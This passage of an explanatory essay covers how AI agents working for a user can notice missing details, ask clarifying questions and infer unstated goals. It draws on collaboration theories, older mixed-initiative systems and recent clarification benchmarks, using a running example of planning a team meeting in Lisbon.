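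Ana and her agent can use a simpler procedure because Ana makes the decisions. They still need a rule for what the agent should do if she doesn't answer. Claude Code's users were in effect arguing about such a rule when they disagreed over whether the agent should continue after a question went unanswered.

### Joint intentions and the duty to report

The other theory comes from *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), which imagines a driver, A, leading another driver, B, until B knows the way home. Suppose that each intends to do his part for as long as the other does, and that both know this. This arrangement doesn't stop A from speeding away if he realizes he doesn't know where B lives, or B from pulling over to enjoy the scenery if he recognizes the road.

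The convoy can fail even if neither of these things happens. If B pulls over because his car has broken down, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop. The drivers need a commitment that they will keep despite such doubts.

Levesque and colleagues define a joint commitment between two parties to a goal, p, which they hold for some reason, q. At the start, both know that p is not yet true and that both want it to become true. The commitment then lasts until both know that p has been achieved, that p is impossible, or that q no longer holds. Throughout that time, both parties know that each of them is in one of three states:

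- It is still pursuing p.
- It believes that p has been achieved, and has the goal of making this known to both of them.
- It believes that p is impossible, and has the goal of making this known to both of them.

A party that privately discovers that the goal is impossible will stop pursuing it, as any rational agent would. But it is then committed to telling the other party, until both know. The researchers compare this to a contract, under which a party must do the work and also be prepared to show the other party that it is done.

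The definition also explains why it makes sense to keep working when a partner may have given up. Joint projects would fail if both parties stopped at the first doubt, and each can rely on the other to say so if the work has become pointless. Ana would therefore owe her agent a message if she canceled the meeting.

When the goal is to perform an action together, the theory predicts that the parties will also signal that they are ready to start, indicate when it is the other's turn, and confirm from time to time that the work is still going on. In conversation, remarks such as "OK" and "uh-huh" do this.

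Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the parties can always reach a shared understanding eventually. They set aside cases where communication is impossible, but Ana's agent cannot reach her for four hours. The theory offers a partial remedy because the reason q can include an expiry date. Ana and her agent could agree beforehand that it will release any held rooms if she has not confirmed them by a certain time. Both would then know when the commitment ends, even if neither can reach the other.

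### What each theory implies about when to speak

Under joint-intention theory, a party speaks mainly when the status of the task changes. SharedPlans also requires parties to communicate earlier, because they have to agree on a recipe, decide who does what and convince each other that they can do it. A party that notices a conflict over resources also has a reason to mention it. For example, if Ana's agent sees that she has promised the team's travel money to another event, it should tell her before it looks at hotels.

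The theories differ most over what a party must do when it gives up. Grosz and Kraus consider joint-intention theory's duty to tell the others too rigid. In their model, a party that drops its own task will try to tell the others if it still wants the joint activity to succeed and believes telling them would help. A party that abandons the whole activity will explain itself only if it has some other reason, such as wanting to work with the same people again. They point out that some people leave without telling anyone, and that designers can build programs to behave either way.

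The stricter rule is better for a delegated agent. Dan's colleagues in the kitchen would soon notice that he had left, but Ana isn't watching her agent, so she would lose the whole afternoon if it stopped without telling her. She also gains nothing from allowing it to do so.

Some experimental evidence supports building in a duty to report. Grosz and Kraus describe how the computer scientist Nick Jennings extended joint-intention theory so that the parties were also committed to a recipe. He used the extended theory to build a group of programs for managing electricity transport, and compared it with versions that had no explicit model of joint intention. The results suggested that the group wasted less work when a program reported to the others that it couldn't do its part. These experiments focused on carrying out plans, so they are weaker evidence about questions asked while a plan is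 still being made.

Neither theory provides a way to calculate whether a particular message is worth the interruption. Eric Horvitz's decision model, explained in a later section, was designed to do this.

### Taking turns at leading

In the 1990s, researchers argued over whether software agents should automate people's work or better graphical interfaces should keep people in control. Hearst's *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* presents a third possibility, in which the person and the computer each contribute what they are best suited to at the most appropriate time. Her example is AIDE, a program that helped people explore data with a statistics package. It suggested what to do next and followed the user's guidance.

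James Allen of the University of Rochester added that the parties need not fix their roles in advance. In the definition that Jiang and Arkin (2015) quote, they can negotiate those roles as the work proceeds. Allen distinguished four levels of initiative that a program might have:

| Level | What the program may do | Example with Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited reporting | Volunteer important information | It tells her about a rail strike in one of her free weeks |
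| Subdialogue initiation | Start a short exchange to clarify or correct something, then return the lead | It asks whether the contractors are coming |
| Fixed subtask initiative | Lead on parts of the task agreed in advance | It chooses the hotel |
| Negotiated initiative | Work out with the person who should lead as the task develops | It offers to take over the agenda when she falls behind |

A program can have more initiative on one part of a task than on another. For example, Ana's agent can take the lead on the hotel while only asking about the guest list.

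Allen's group built TRAINS-95, in which a person and a program planned train routes between American cities by talking to each other. The person chose the destinations and could reject or change a route. The program worked out routes and pointed out problems such as congestion. Its designers deliberately gave it a weak route planner so that people would have to work with it instead of leaving everything to it. The evaluation measured how long people took and how good their routes were, and suggested that most native English speakers could use the system with almost no training. It showed that this way of working was practical, but did not isolate how much sharing the initiative contributed.

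The group's next system, TRIPS, handled harder problems, such as evacuating an island before a storm. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) describes an approach in which either the user or the system can propose a goal. The system uses a formal model based on joint-intention theory both to handle its own commitments and to interpret what the user says and does.

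Charles Rich and Candace Sidner built Collagen at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory to apply SharedPlans to ordinary software. Sidner had worked with Grosz on the original version of SharedPlans. A developer supplied recipes for an application, such as one for planning air travel. Collagen tracked which steps the user had completed and could suggest or perform the next one. A later version inferred from the user's actions which recipe the user was following, and could ask when the actions left this unclear. In its developers' demonstration, this inference reduced how much the user had to tell the program.

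NASA used a program called MAPGEN to plan the daily activities of its Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Scientists requested observations and gave them priorities, and the program fitted them into a schedule that obeyed the mission's rules and the rover's limits. When a human planner moved one activity, the program moved others to keep the schedule valid. The planners decided what went into the final schedule.

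MAPGEN remained in use for years, which is stronger evidence of its value than a laboratory test would be. Its developers learned that planners often preferred to build a schedule piece by piece, because a complete automatic schedule was hard to understand and check. Planners also wanted better explanations of why an activity would not fit. If an agent gives Ana a complete trip plan, she may also find it hard to understand and check, even if every choice in it is sound.

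### Ana's task as a partial shared plan

The table lays out Ana's task the same way as Kate and Dan's dinner, showing the plan just after she makes her request.

| Part of the plan | State | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day team meeting in Lisbon in March | Settled | Ana |
| Spending limit | Settled, but the agent has to look it up | Ana's company |
| Week | Open, with two candidates | The agent proposes one, and Ana can change it |
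| Guest list | Open | Ana |
| Meeting room | Open, and added to the recipe by the agent | The agent |
| Hotel | Open, and assigned to the agent | The agent |
| Number of bedrooms | Waiting for the guest list | The agent, by counting |
| Non-refundable deposit | Waiting for the hotel and for permission | Ana |
| Flights | Waiting for the week | Each colleague |

The layout shows the agent what it can do while Ana is busy. It can compare hotels and look for a meeting room, but it can't fix the number of bedrooms until she settles the guest list. If the agent finds that no hotel in either week fits the spending limit, the goal is impossible as it stands, and joint-intention theory requires the agent to tell her.

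The deposit shows a weakness in the rule that whoever has a task decides how to do it. Ana assigned the hotel booking to the agent, and paying a deposit is part of booking, so the rule would let the agent pay. A designer can prevent this by adding a constraint to the whole task that the agent may not make a non-refundable payment without Ana's approval. Constraints pass down the tree, so the hotel booking and every other step inherit it. The designer still has to know to add this constraint, because the recipe for booking a hotel won't include it.

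### What the older systems had that language-model agents lack

Collagen used recipes that a person had written. If a recipe for air travel required a departure date, the program could check whether it had one and ask the user if it did not. TRAINS-95 dealt only with trains, cities and routes, so its designers knew in advance what could be missing from a plan. But each program could do only what somebody had prepared it for.

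A language-model agent can draft a recipe for almost any task, including ones its developers never considered, but it usually has no fixed list of the details the task requires. For Ana's meeting, it may produce a sensible sequence of steps that begins with a search for hotels for eight people, without treating the number eight as an assumption.

Some of what the older systems did is still useful, whatever technology a program uses. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) draws on ten requirements for machine teammates that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues set out in 2004. They include making one's current state obvious, communicating one's intentions, accepting direction and limiting the effort of coordination. In Stefik's example, two men are cleaning adjacent rooms. Bob plugs in a vacuum cleaner and leaves to answer the phone, and Steve sees it standing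 idle and takes it to the other room. Both are acting sensibly, but neither knows what the other is in the middle of doing.

A designer can reduce this problem by having the agent write out its plan as a table like Ana's, showing the state of each part and who settles it. The harness can store the table, update it after every answer and show it to the user. It can also block any step that violates a constraint on the whole task, and send a message when the agent finishes or gives up. Ana could then glance at the table between meetings and see that the bedrooms can't be settled until she provides her guest list. But the harness can check only what the agent has written down, so it won't detect that the guest list is missing if the agent never listed the guests as an open matter.

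## Noticing that something is missing

Ana's agent can list the guests as undecided only if it notices that she hasn't settled them. Researchers have tried several ways of making agents notice such gaps, and each tends to miss certain kinds.

### Why a language model fills the blank

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. People who write about booking rooms usually know how many they need, so they include the number. A model trained on such text tends to supply a plausible number too, because leaving a blank or saying that nobody has decided yet would be a less likely continuation.

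Tools make missing information harder to notice. To use one, an agent writes a call with a value for each piece of information the tool needs. If a user asks about today's weather without naming a city and the agent puts "London" in the call, the tool returns a real forecast, and nothing in the result shows that the agent chose the city.

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) blame next-token training for models' tendency to make up missing arguments. Their experiments measured this tendency but did not isolate its cause. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) point to another possible cause: developers have largely optimized agents to work without help.

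### How often models asked about missing arguments

Wang and colleagues studied what people leave out of instructions by giving ten volunteers the descriptions of 100 real online tools and collecting 1,000 instructions for using them. Of the faulty instructions, 56.0 percent lacked key information, such as a request for an alarm with no time. Another 17.3 percent contained mistakes, 15.3 percent were requests for something the tools could not do, and 11.3 percent contained a reference with more than one possible meaning.

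The researchers then built a test, Noisy ToolBench, by introducing these four faults into 200 clear instructions. For each one, annotators wrote down the question an agent should ask and the user's answer. A program played the user and gave the answer only if the agent's question was close enough to the expected one.

The study tested each model with a standard prompt and with one called Ask-when-Needed, which told the model to compare the instruction with the tool's documentation before every call and to ask for anything missing. The table shows the results for instructions that lacked key information, with the simpler of the two agent designs.

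| Model | Asked the right question, standard prompt | Asked the right question, Ask-when-Needed | Correct tool calls, standard prompt | Correct tool calls, Ask-when-Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

These are old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The difference between the prompts is more informative, because it shows that the models could often find the gap when instructed to look for it. Less obvious faults were harder to catch. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o asked the right question about 18 percent of the ambiguous references and 12 percent of the mistakes.

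Every instruction in the main test was faulty, which favors a prompt that encourages questions. The researchers therefore also counted irrelevant and repeated questions. GPT-4o asked an average of 0.62 of these per instruction when key information was missing.

Ask-when-Needed uses the tool's documentation as a checklist, much as Collagen used its recipes. The checklist helps only if the agent notices that a value is missing. A hotel tool requires a number of guests, but an agent that has already settled on eight will treat that argument as filled. Suri, Mathur and colleagues address this in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* by tracking uncertainty over the possible values of each argument. They separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model will predict. An agent can be quite sure that it will write "eight" while having little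 evidence that Ana wants eight.

An agent can get a good result without noticing the gap. In the table, o3-mini made correct calls for 16 percent of the incomplete instructions without asking a single right question. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, includes 28 tasks in which the agent needs to work out which item the user means. Reviewers examined the successful runs of several models and found that in 20 of 23 by a model called Terra and 18 of 21 by Gemini, the agent had chosen the right item while at least two candidates still fitted the request. To find out whether an agent notices gaps, a designer therefore has to check what the agent knew when it made each choice.

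### Comparing several attempts

One way to find a gap is to have the model do the same task several times and see whether the results differ. If Ana's agent drafts ten plans and they split between the two free weeks in March, her request probably did not settle the dates.

ClarifyGPT applies this idea to programming. It generates several programs from one request, runs them on the same inputs and writes questions about any differences in their behavior. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four models on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each underspecified task came with a list of questions an agent should ask. On average, 17 percent of ClarifyGPT's questions matched one on the list (its precision), and it asked 28 percent of the listed questions (its recall). Simply prompting the model to ask when necessary gave 42 percent precision and 19 percent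 recall.

The precision is low because programs written from a clear request can still behave differently if one of them has a bug. Plans can also differ in ways that don't matter to the user. Ana's agent might name ten different hotels in ten drafts when she would be happy with any of them.

The opposite failure, a confident error in which every sample contains the same wrong guess, is more dangerous. If the team's regular calendar entry lists eight people, all ten drafts may book eight bedrooms even though Ana also wants the two contractors there. Drawing more samples will not reveal the error, because they all come from the same model with the same information, so their agreement shows only that the model would probably write "eight" again.

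Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, starts from possible questions instead. The model lists as many as it can and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers and writes three programs for each. CONTRA runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer give the same result, and that result differs between the two answers.

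Ana's agent could do the same by drafting three plans with the contractors and three without them. The number of bedrooms would change, so the agent would keep the question. The test exposes the confident error by making the model work through the answer it would not have chosen. However, the agent still has to think of the question, and the test doesn't show whether Ana cares about the difference, since choosing a different hotel would also change the plan.

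CONTRA reached 45 percent precision and 38 percent recall, outperforming the methods it was compared with on both. It still missed most of the listed questions, partly because each method could ask at most five per task. Before CONTRA applied that limit, the questions it had kept covered about half the list.

Repeated attempts also take much more computation. An agent that takes 40 steps and samples five possible actions at each one makes 200 calls to the model instead of 40.

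### Reporting two kinds of uncertainty

Having the agent report how uncertain it is as it works takes less compute. A single confidence score is hard to interpret, though, because an agent can be unsure either of how to do the task or of what the user wants. Only the second kind of doubt is a reason to ask the user what they meant.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, splits the score in two. At every step, the agent reports:

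- **Request uncertainty**, which is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference that they did not state, and 1 if critical details are missing.
- **Action confidence**, from 0 to 1, which is how likely the agent thinks its next action is to advance the task as it understands it.

Before choosing an action, the agent gives a score for request uncertainty and a reason for that score. If the score is 0.5 or higher, it must ask for clarification. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. This test suits Ana's task because she would accept any of dozens of hotels but not just any guest list.

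Matsnev tested five models on 100 simulated shopping tasks and 100 simulated household tasks, and removed information from half of them. A shopping request might lose its color and material, leaving only the product and a price limit. A household request might become "put a mug somewhere". In the table, precision is the share of tasks that were incomplete among those where the agent asked a question, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks where it asked one.

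| Model | Shopping precision | Shopping recall | Household precision | Household recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7% | 10.5% | 93.8% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 54.7% | 70.0% | 59.1% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 82.9% | 73.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.0% | 51.1% | 56.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.5% | 25.5% | 71.4% | 72.9% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Splitting the single confidence score raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks. An agent that asked about every task would score about 0.67, because half of the tasks were incomplete. By this measure, the method did worse than constant asking on shopping tasks and about as well on household tasks, though it asked fewer needless questions.

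The shopping tasks may have been harder because their gaps are less visible. "Put a mug somewhere" is obviously incomplete, but a request for a shirt under $40 looks like something a person might want. Ana's request, like the one for the shirt, reads as complete, and nothing in its wording points to the contractors.

Self-reports also fail when the model is overconfident. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate in every setting Matsnev examined. Matsnev suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. Similarly, an agent that has already read "her team" as eight people may report a request uncertainty of 0.

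Reporting also takes effort away from the task. Across all the tests, average task success fell from 28.6 percent with the simplest confidence report to 27.0 percent with the two signals. The drop is small, but when Matsnev read through the failures, he found that agents often reasoned at length about whether the goal was complete and then gave little thought to what to do. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to recognize incomplete requests instead of relying on prompts. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes one way to do this, by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty.

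### Giving the job to a second agent

A designer can have a second agent look for gaps so that the main agent doesn't have to divide its attention. Edwards and Schuster took bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software repair tasks, removed information from them, and split the work between two agents. The main agent explored and edited the code, while an "intent agent" followed the record of its work and looked for signs that something was missing.

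With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article summarizing a revised version of the study, adds that an agent that could not ask questions resolved 54.8 percent, and one with the complete reports resolved 70.4 percent. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the missing information.

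The pair asked questions on 68.8 percent of the 500 tasks, with an average of 3.06 questions on each. On the tasks where it did not ask, it resolved 76.92 percent, and the agent that could not ask resolved 77.56 percent, a difference of one task out of 156. On the tasks where the pair did ask, it resolved 66 percent, while the agent that could not ask resolved only about 44 percent, a figure inferred from the published results. So the intent agent was good at identifying tasks where an answer would help.

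Asking more questions did not raise the overall share of tasks resolved. With the model Kimi K2.6, the pair of agents asked on 87 percent of the tasks and averaged 8.71 questions, but its overall resolution rate was also 69.4 percent. The second agent may also have caught gaps sooner. With Claude, the single agent asked 43.9 percent of its questions late in the work, when it had probably already built on a guess, while the pair asked about 85 percent of its questions in the early and middle stages.

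All of these tasks lacked information, so the results do not show how often the pair would interrupt someone whose instructions were complete. Fang and colleagues' test did include complete tasks, and the second agent did less well on it, with 33 percent precision and 24 percent recall. It found slightly more of the listed questions than a simple prompt did but asked more needless ones. But those tasks were short programs, which gave the second agent a much smaller record of work to examine than a software repair would.

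A second agent can also make the same confident error as the first, especially if both run on the same model. If the main agent's notes say "eight guests", the intent agent may accept the number as fact. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the intent agent Ana's original message and requiring it to trace every value in the plan to something she wrote or to a document. It would then trace the number eight to a calendar entry for a different meeting, which is weak evidence about who should come to Lisbon.

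### Underestimating how much is missing

An agent that notices one gap may overlook others. Huang and colleagues studied this with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems. In one test, models read logic puzzles and chose how many more facts they needed to solve each one, from zero to four, or answered that they were not sure.

The models classified only 0.6 percent of the incomplete puzzles as complete. But when a puzzle lacked two or more facts, they counted the missing facts correctly less than half the time. When two facts were missing, their count was too low more than four times as often as it was too high.

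The models had even more trouble naming the missing facts. No model identified the right set in more than 40 percent of the puzzles that lacked two facts, or 20 percent of those that lacked three, and telling them how many facts to look for helped only modestly. The models could solve the puzzles when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was working out what to ask.

The 0.6 percent figure seems to conflict with the results from Noisy ToolBench, where some models hardly ever asked. The results probably differ because the puzzle test told models to judge how much was missing, whereas agents given ordinary tasks get no such instruction. Ask-when-Needed improved results by giving models that kind of instruction.

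A general sense that something is missing appears to be of little use by itself. Huang and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found almost no association between this sense and whether a model recovered after a poor first question. Models recovered more often when their early reasoning had mentioned the specific facts they needed. A single request-uncertainty score is weak here because a score of 1 for Ana's request would not show the harness whether the agent had thought of the contractors.

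The models also tended to stop asking before they had enough information. Ana's agent could ask about the contractors, get a clear answer and treat her request as complete without considering the deposit. It should therefore look for missing information again after every answer and as it works, because some gaps appear only once an agent has begun. *HiL Bench* builds its tasks around such gaps.

### Which of Ana's open matters each method would catch

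No one has run these methods on Ana's request, but the way they work suggests what each would do.

| Open matter | Comparing several drafts | Reporting request uncertainty | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Catches it if the drafts choose different weeks | Probably catches it, because the request gives no dates | Probably catches it |
| Hotel | Flags it needlessly, because the drafts name different hotels | Lets it pass if the agent judges that any suitable hotel would do | Lets it pass if it applies the same test |
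| Budget | May miss it if every draft picks a mid-priced hotel | Probably catches it, because trips usually have a budget | Probably catches it, and can point to the travel policy |
| Contractors | Misses it if every draft assumes eight people | Catches it only if the agent questions what "team" means | Catches it if it traces the number eight to its source |
| Deposit | Misses it if every draft pays | Probably misses it, because the agent knows what Ana wants | Catches it only if its instructions cover permission |

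All three methods are poorly suited to the deposit because they are designed to detect missing information about the task, and here the agent lacks permission. Its drafts would match, its uncertainty about the request would be low, and its confidence in the payment would be high. The harness can enforce a constraint on non-refundable payments whether or not the agent notices that it lacks permission.

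## Inferring a sub-goal the user did not state

Once Ana's agent has listed the guests as an open question, it can try to infer what she wants before asking her. People often do this for one another. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, a helper who brings three of each has inferred that the person is setting the table for three, though nobody mentioned a number.

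### Which plan would make the request sensible

Computer scientists call this plan recognition, which means inferring a person's plan from what they say and do. The helper thinks of plans the person might have and considers whether someone with each plan would make this request. Older programs took the candidate plans from written recipes like those in SharedPlans, but a language model can suggest them itself.

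The meeting room is an easy case, because Ana's request makes little sense without one. The contractors are harder, because her request is sensible whether or not she wants them there. The agent has to judge which plan is more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For a candidate goal g and a piece of evidence e:

P(g | e) = P(e | g) × P(g) ÷ Σ P(e | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is the probability of the goal before the agent sees the evidence. P(e | g), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence given that goal. The sum runs over all candidate goals so that their probabilities add up to 1. The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to the contractors, starting from even odds.

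| Evidence | Likelihood if Ana wants them there | Likelihood if she does not | Probability that she wants them there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| She wrote "my team" and did not mention the contractors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| The team's weekly calendar entry leaves them out | 0.6 | 0.8 | 29% |
| Last week she asked both of them if they were free in March | 0.3 | 0.05 | 71% |

For the first piece of evidence, the agent multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 to get 0.25, and 0.5 by 0.9 to get 0.45. The first product is 36 percent of their sum. Each later row starts from the result of the row above it.

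The answer depends on how accurate the likelihoods are. The agent gave Ana's message to the contractors a lot of weight because it saw little reason for her to send it unless she wanted them in Lisbon. But she might want them to cover for the team while everyone else is away. If she would be just as likely to send the message in that case, it isn't evidence for either goal, and the probability goes back to 29 percent. The calculation also treats the pieces of evidence as independent. If Ana thinks of her team as the eight people on the calendar entry, the first two pieces of evidence reflect the same habit, and the agent has partly counted it twice. And the rule can't assign a probability to a goal the agent never listed, such as inviting only one of the contractors.

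An agent that acts on a sound estimate of 71 percent still has a 29 percent chance of booking for the wrong group. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake would be. LookOut, an early calendar assistant described in a later section, took into account both an estimate of this kind and the drawbacks of acting and asking.

### Instructions as part of a joint plan

Inverse planning calculates the likelihoods instead of guessing them. It assumes that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. The program plans forward from each candidate goal and checks how well the resulting plan predicts what the person did. A common version makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the expected time or effort needed to reach the goal after taking that action. A higher β makes inefficient choices less probable.

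*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to language. Its system, CLIPS, assumes that a speaker has worked out a plan for both parties, is carrying out one part of it, and mentions a few of the remaining steps. For each candidate goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan and picks out some steps the speaker might mention. A language model then scores how likely the speaker would be to express those steps in the words they used. CLIPS combines this score with the likelihood of the speaker's actions, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

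CLIPS updates its beliefs about the person's goal based on what the person does, not on its own behavior. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it could take that as evidence that the person's goal required no help. Ana's agent would make a similar mistake if it took the eight bedrooms in its own draft as a sign that she wanted eight.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a game where a player tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. They also asked 100 people to judge what the player wanted and how best to help. The table shows the average probability that each method and the human participants gave to the true goal.

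| Method | Game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a model that accepts images | 0.29 | Not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | Not tested |

Words and actions together were much more informative than either alone. In one problem, the player asked for a red key but needed two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetched both. In another, the player asked CLIPS to open a red door when there were two, and it chose the one that led to both of the gems the player might want. A helper can therefore sometimes act well without knowing exactly what the user's goal is. Ana's agent could do the same by considering only hotels with at least ten free rooms, which would suit either guest list.

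These results are now mostly of historical interest. CLIPS was given the rules of each world and every possible goal, which made the calculation feasible, and it could not ask questions. GPT-4V is long out of date, and it was given only one picture of each problem along with the rules.

### Goals that nobody can list in advance

The agent has to generate Ana's possible goals itself rather than choose from a fixed list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose goals, score them and revise the list as a person acts. In the paper's example, someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, so the robot fetches pasta. Several pasta dishes are still possible, so the robot asks whether the person wants red or white sauce. It asks only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold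 based on how disruptive a question would be. The threshold is highest just after a question and then falls over time. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to produce candidate goals and their probabilities directly, because planning forward from every conceivable goal would take too much computation.

Inferring a goal from someone's actions remained hard for GPT-5. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 household episodes in which a person does several things and then asks a robot for an object. When prompted to infer the person's goal before acting, GPT-5 chose the right object in 81 percent of episodes where the request was literal, 18 percent where it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, and 7 percent where the request was still ambiguous given those actions. The 18 percent is the better measure of goal inference, because doing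 well on the last group requires knowing the person's tastes.

The researchers also tried replacing the reasoning instructions with a written description and a picture of each step, both generated from the text of the episode. GPT-5's overall success rate was 29.1 percent with the descriptions and pictures and 28.7 percent with the reasoning instructions, a difference well within chance. The descriptions and pictures added no facts to those in the text. Similarly, Ana's agent would gain no evidence by writing itself a long account of her likely intentions.

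### Evidence from the surroundings and from convention

Much of the evidence about an unstated sub-goal is in the agent's environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes 205 simulated phone tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can share a podcast, with one earbud each. The phone's settings show stereo sound with the balance far to the right. Unless the agent switches to mono and centers the balance, one listener will hear much less than the other.

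The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3 percent of the tasks. Models would probably do better on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. They also examined 156 partly successful runs and found that agents often acted without checking calendars or settings they could have read. *AURA* (2026) addresses this by having an agent estimate, before it uses any tool, how far the literal request falls short of what the user probably needs. The estimate determines how many checks the agent makes. If the staff directory shows that one of Ana's colleagues uses a wheelchair, an agent that checks it would add step-free access to the hotel requirements.

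Convention can help where the surroundings offer no evidence. Ana did not say that her colleagues should have separate bedrooms, but almost anyone arranging a work trip would assume it. *What Prompts Don't Say* measured how often models meet such expectations by default. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in more than 98 percent of its answers. The share of such cases was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 percent for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations.

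A trip to Portugal also has requirements that apply only to some travelers. Someone on Ana's team may need a visa, depending on nationality, and a model that usually writes good itineraries may still not mention it. The agent can infer from convention what most travelers need, but it has to check the facts about these travelers.

Default behavior also varied with the wording of the prompt. On unstated requirements, success rates had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated ones. After a model update, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess better. Still, designers who rely on behavior they haven't specified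 should test it again whenever the model changes.

### When the user states a priority but not how to judge it

Users can say what matters to them and still leave a gap. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two research agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One agent was built on an OpenAI model and the other on an Anthropic model. The researchers asked for special attention to long-term growth in 12 of the 36 runs and to resilience in another 12, and gave no priority in the remaining 12.

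Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it, but neither agent asked what the user meant by it. The prompt gave no criteria for judging growth, and the agents used different ones. Four of the OpenAI agent's growth reports named a stronger company, and all four chose Microsoft after considering risk or predictability. Two of the Anthropic agent's growth reports named one, and both chose Alphabet because it was growing faster. All nine resilience reports that named a stronger company chose Microsoft, but the OpenAI agent cited its lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, while the Anthropic agent cited its credit ratings.

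This was one comparison on one day, and the agents had different tools and settings, so the results do not show that the models caused the difference. But they show that an agent can follow a priority faithfully and still make the deciding choice itself. The Anthropic agent cited an average of 35 sources per report, but it could not have learned from any of them whether this user preferred fast or steady growth. Similarly, if Ana had asked for a "convenient" hotel, the agent could have used a map to find the distances to the airport and the meeting room, but not to find out which of them she cared about.

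### When more searching does not help

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) tested what agents do when a search cannot settle what the user meant. The test, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps of web research to answer. The researchers made one to three steps in each question ambiguous, for example by writing a description that fitted several people, products or versions. An agent could search, answer or ask a simulated user, who would give it a clue.

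The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1 percent of the questions correctly. Its score rose to 71.4 percent when the researchers removed the ambiguity, and fell to 2.4 percent on the original questions without a search tool. The agents needed to search, but searching could not replace the missing clue. The researchers then sorted the agents' behavior at 146 ambiguous steps and compared how often agents got past them with each approach, averaged over nine models.

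| What the agent did | Steps it got past |
|---|---|
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

The agents chose their own approach and may have searched longest at the hardest steps, so the table doesn't prove that extra searching made their guesses worse. For one model, guesses after heavy searching were slightly better, but the extra searches clearly did not solve the agents' problem. The test also favored asking, because the simulated user was always available and always had a helpful clue, which won't always be true in practice. *InteractComp*, a similar test of 17 models, also found that even the best model did poorly when it had to decide for itself whether to ask. The same models did much better when the researchers gave them the missing context.

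These results limit the earlier advice to check documents before asking. An agent should look up what a record can settle, but it should not search for what only the user knows. By Bayes' rule, a search result is informative about the user's goal only if it is more likely under one possible goal than under another. Ana's agent could read fifty hotel websites and find the same things whether or not she wanted the contractors there. A draft invitation or a budget for ten people would be informative, because she would be much more likely to have written it if she wanted them to come.

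So before each search, the agent should be able to name a record that might contain the answer. For the contractors, it can check Ana's drafts, the meeting budget and her recent messages. If they don't contain the answer, it should stop searching and ask her. The searches can still make its question more specific. If the agent has found her message to the contractors, for example, it can ask whether she wants them in Lisbon or covering for the team at home.

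### When past choices mislead

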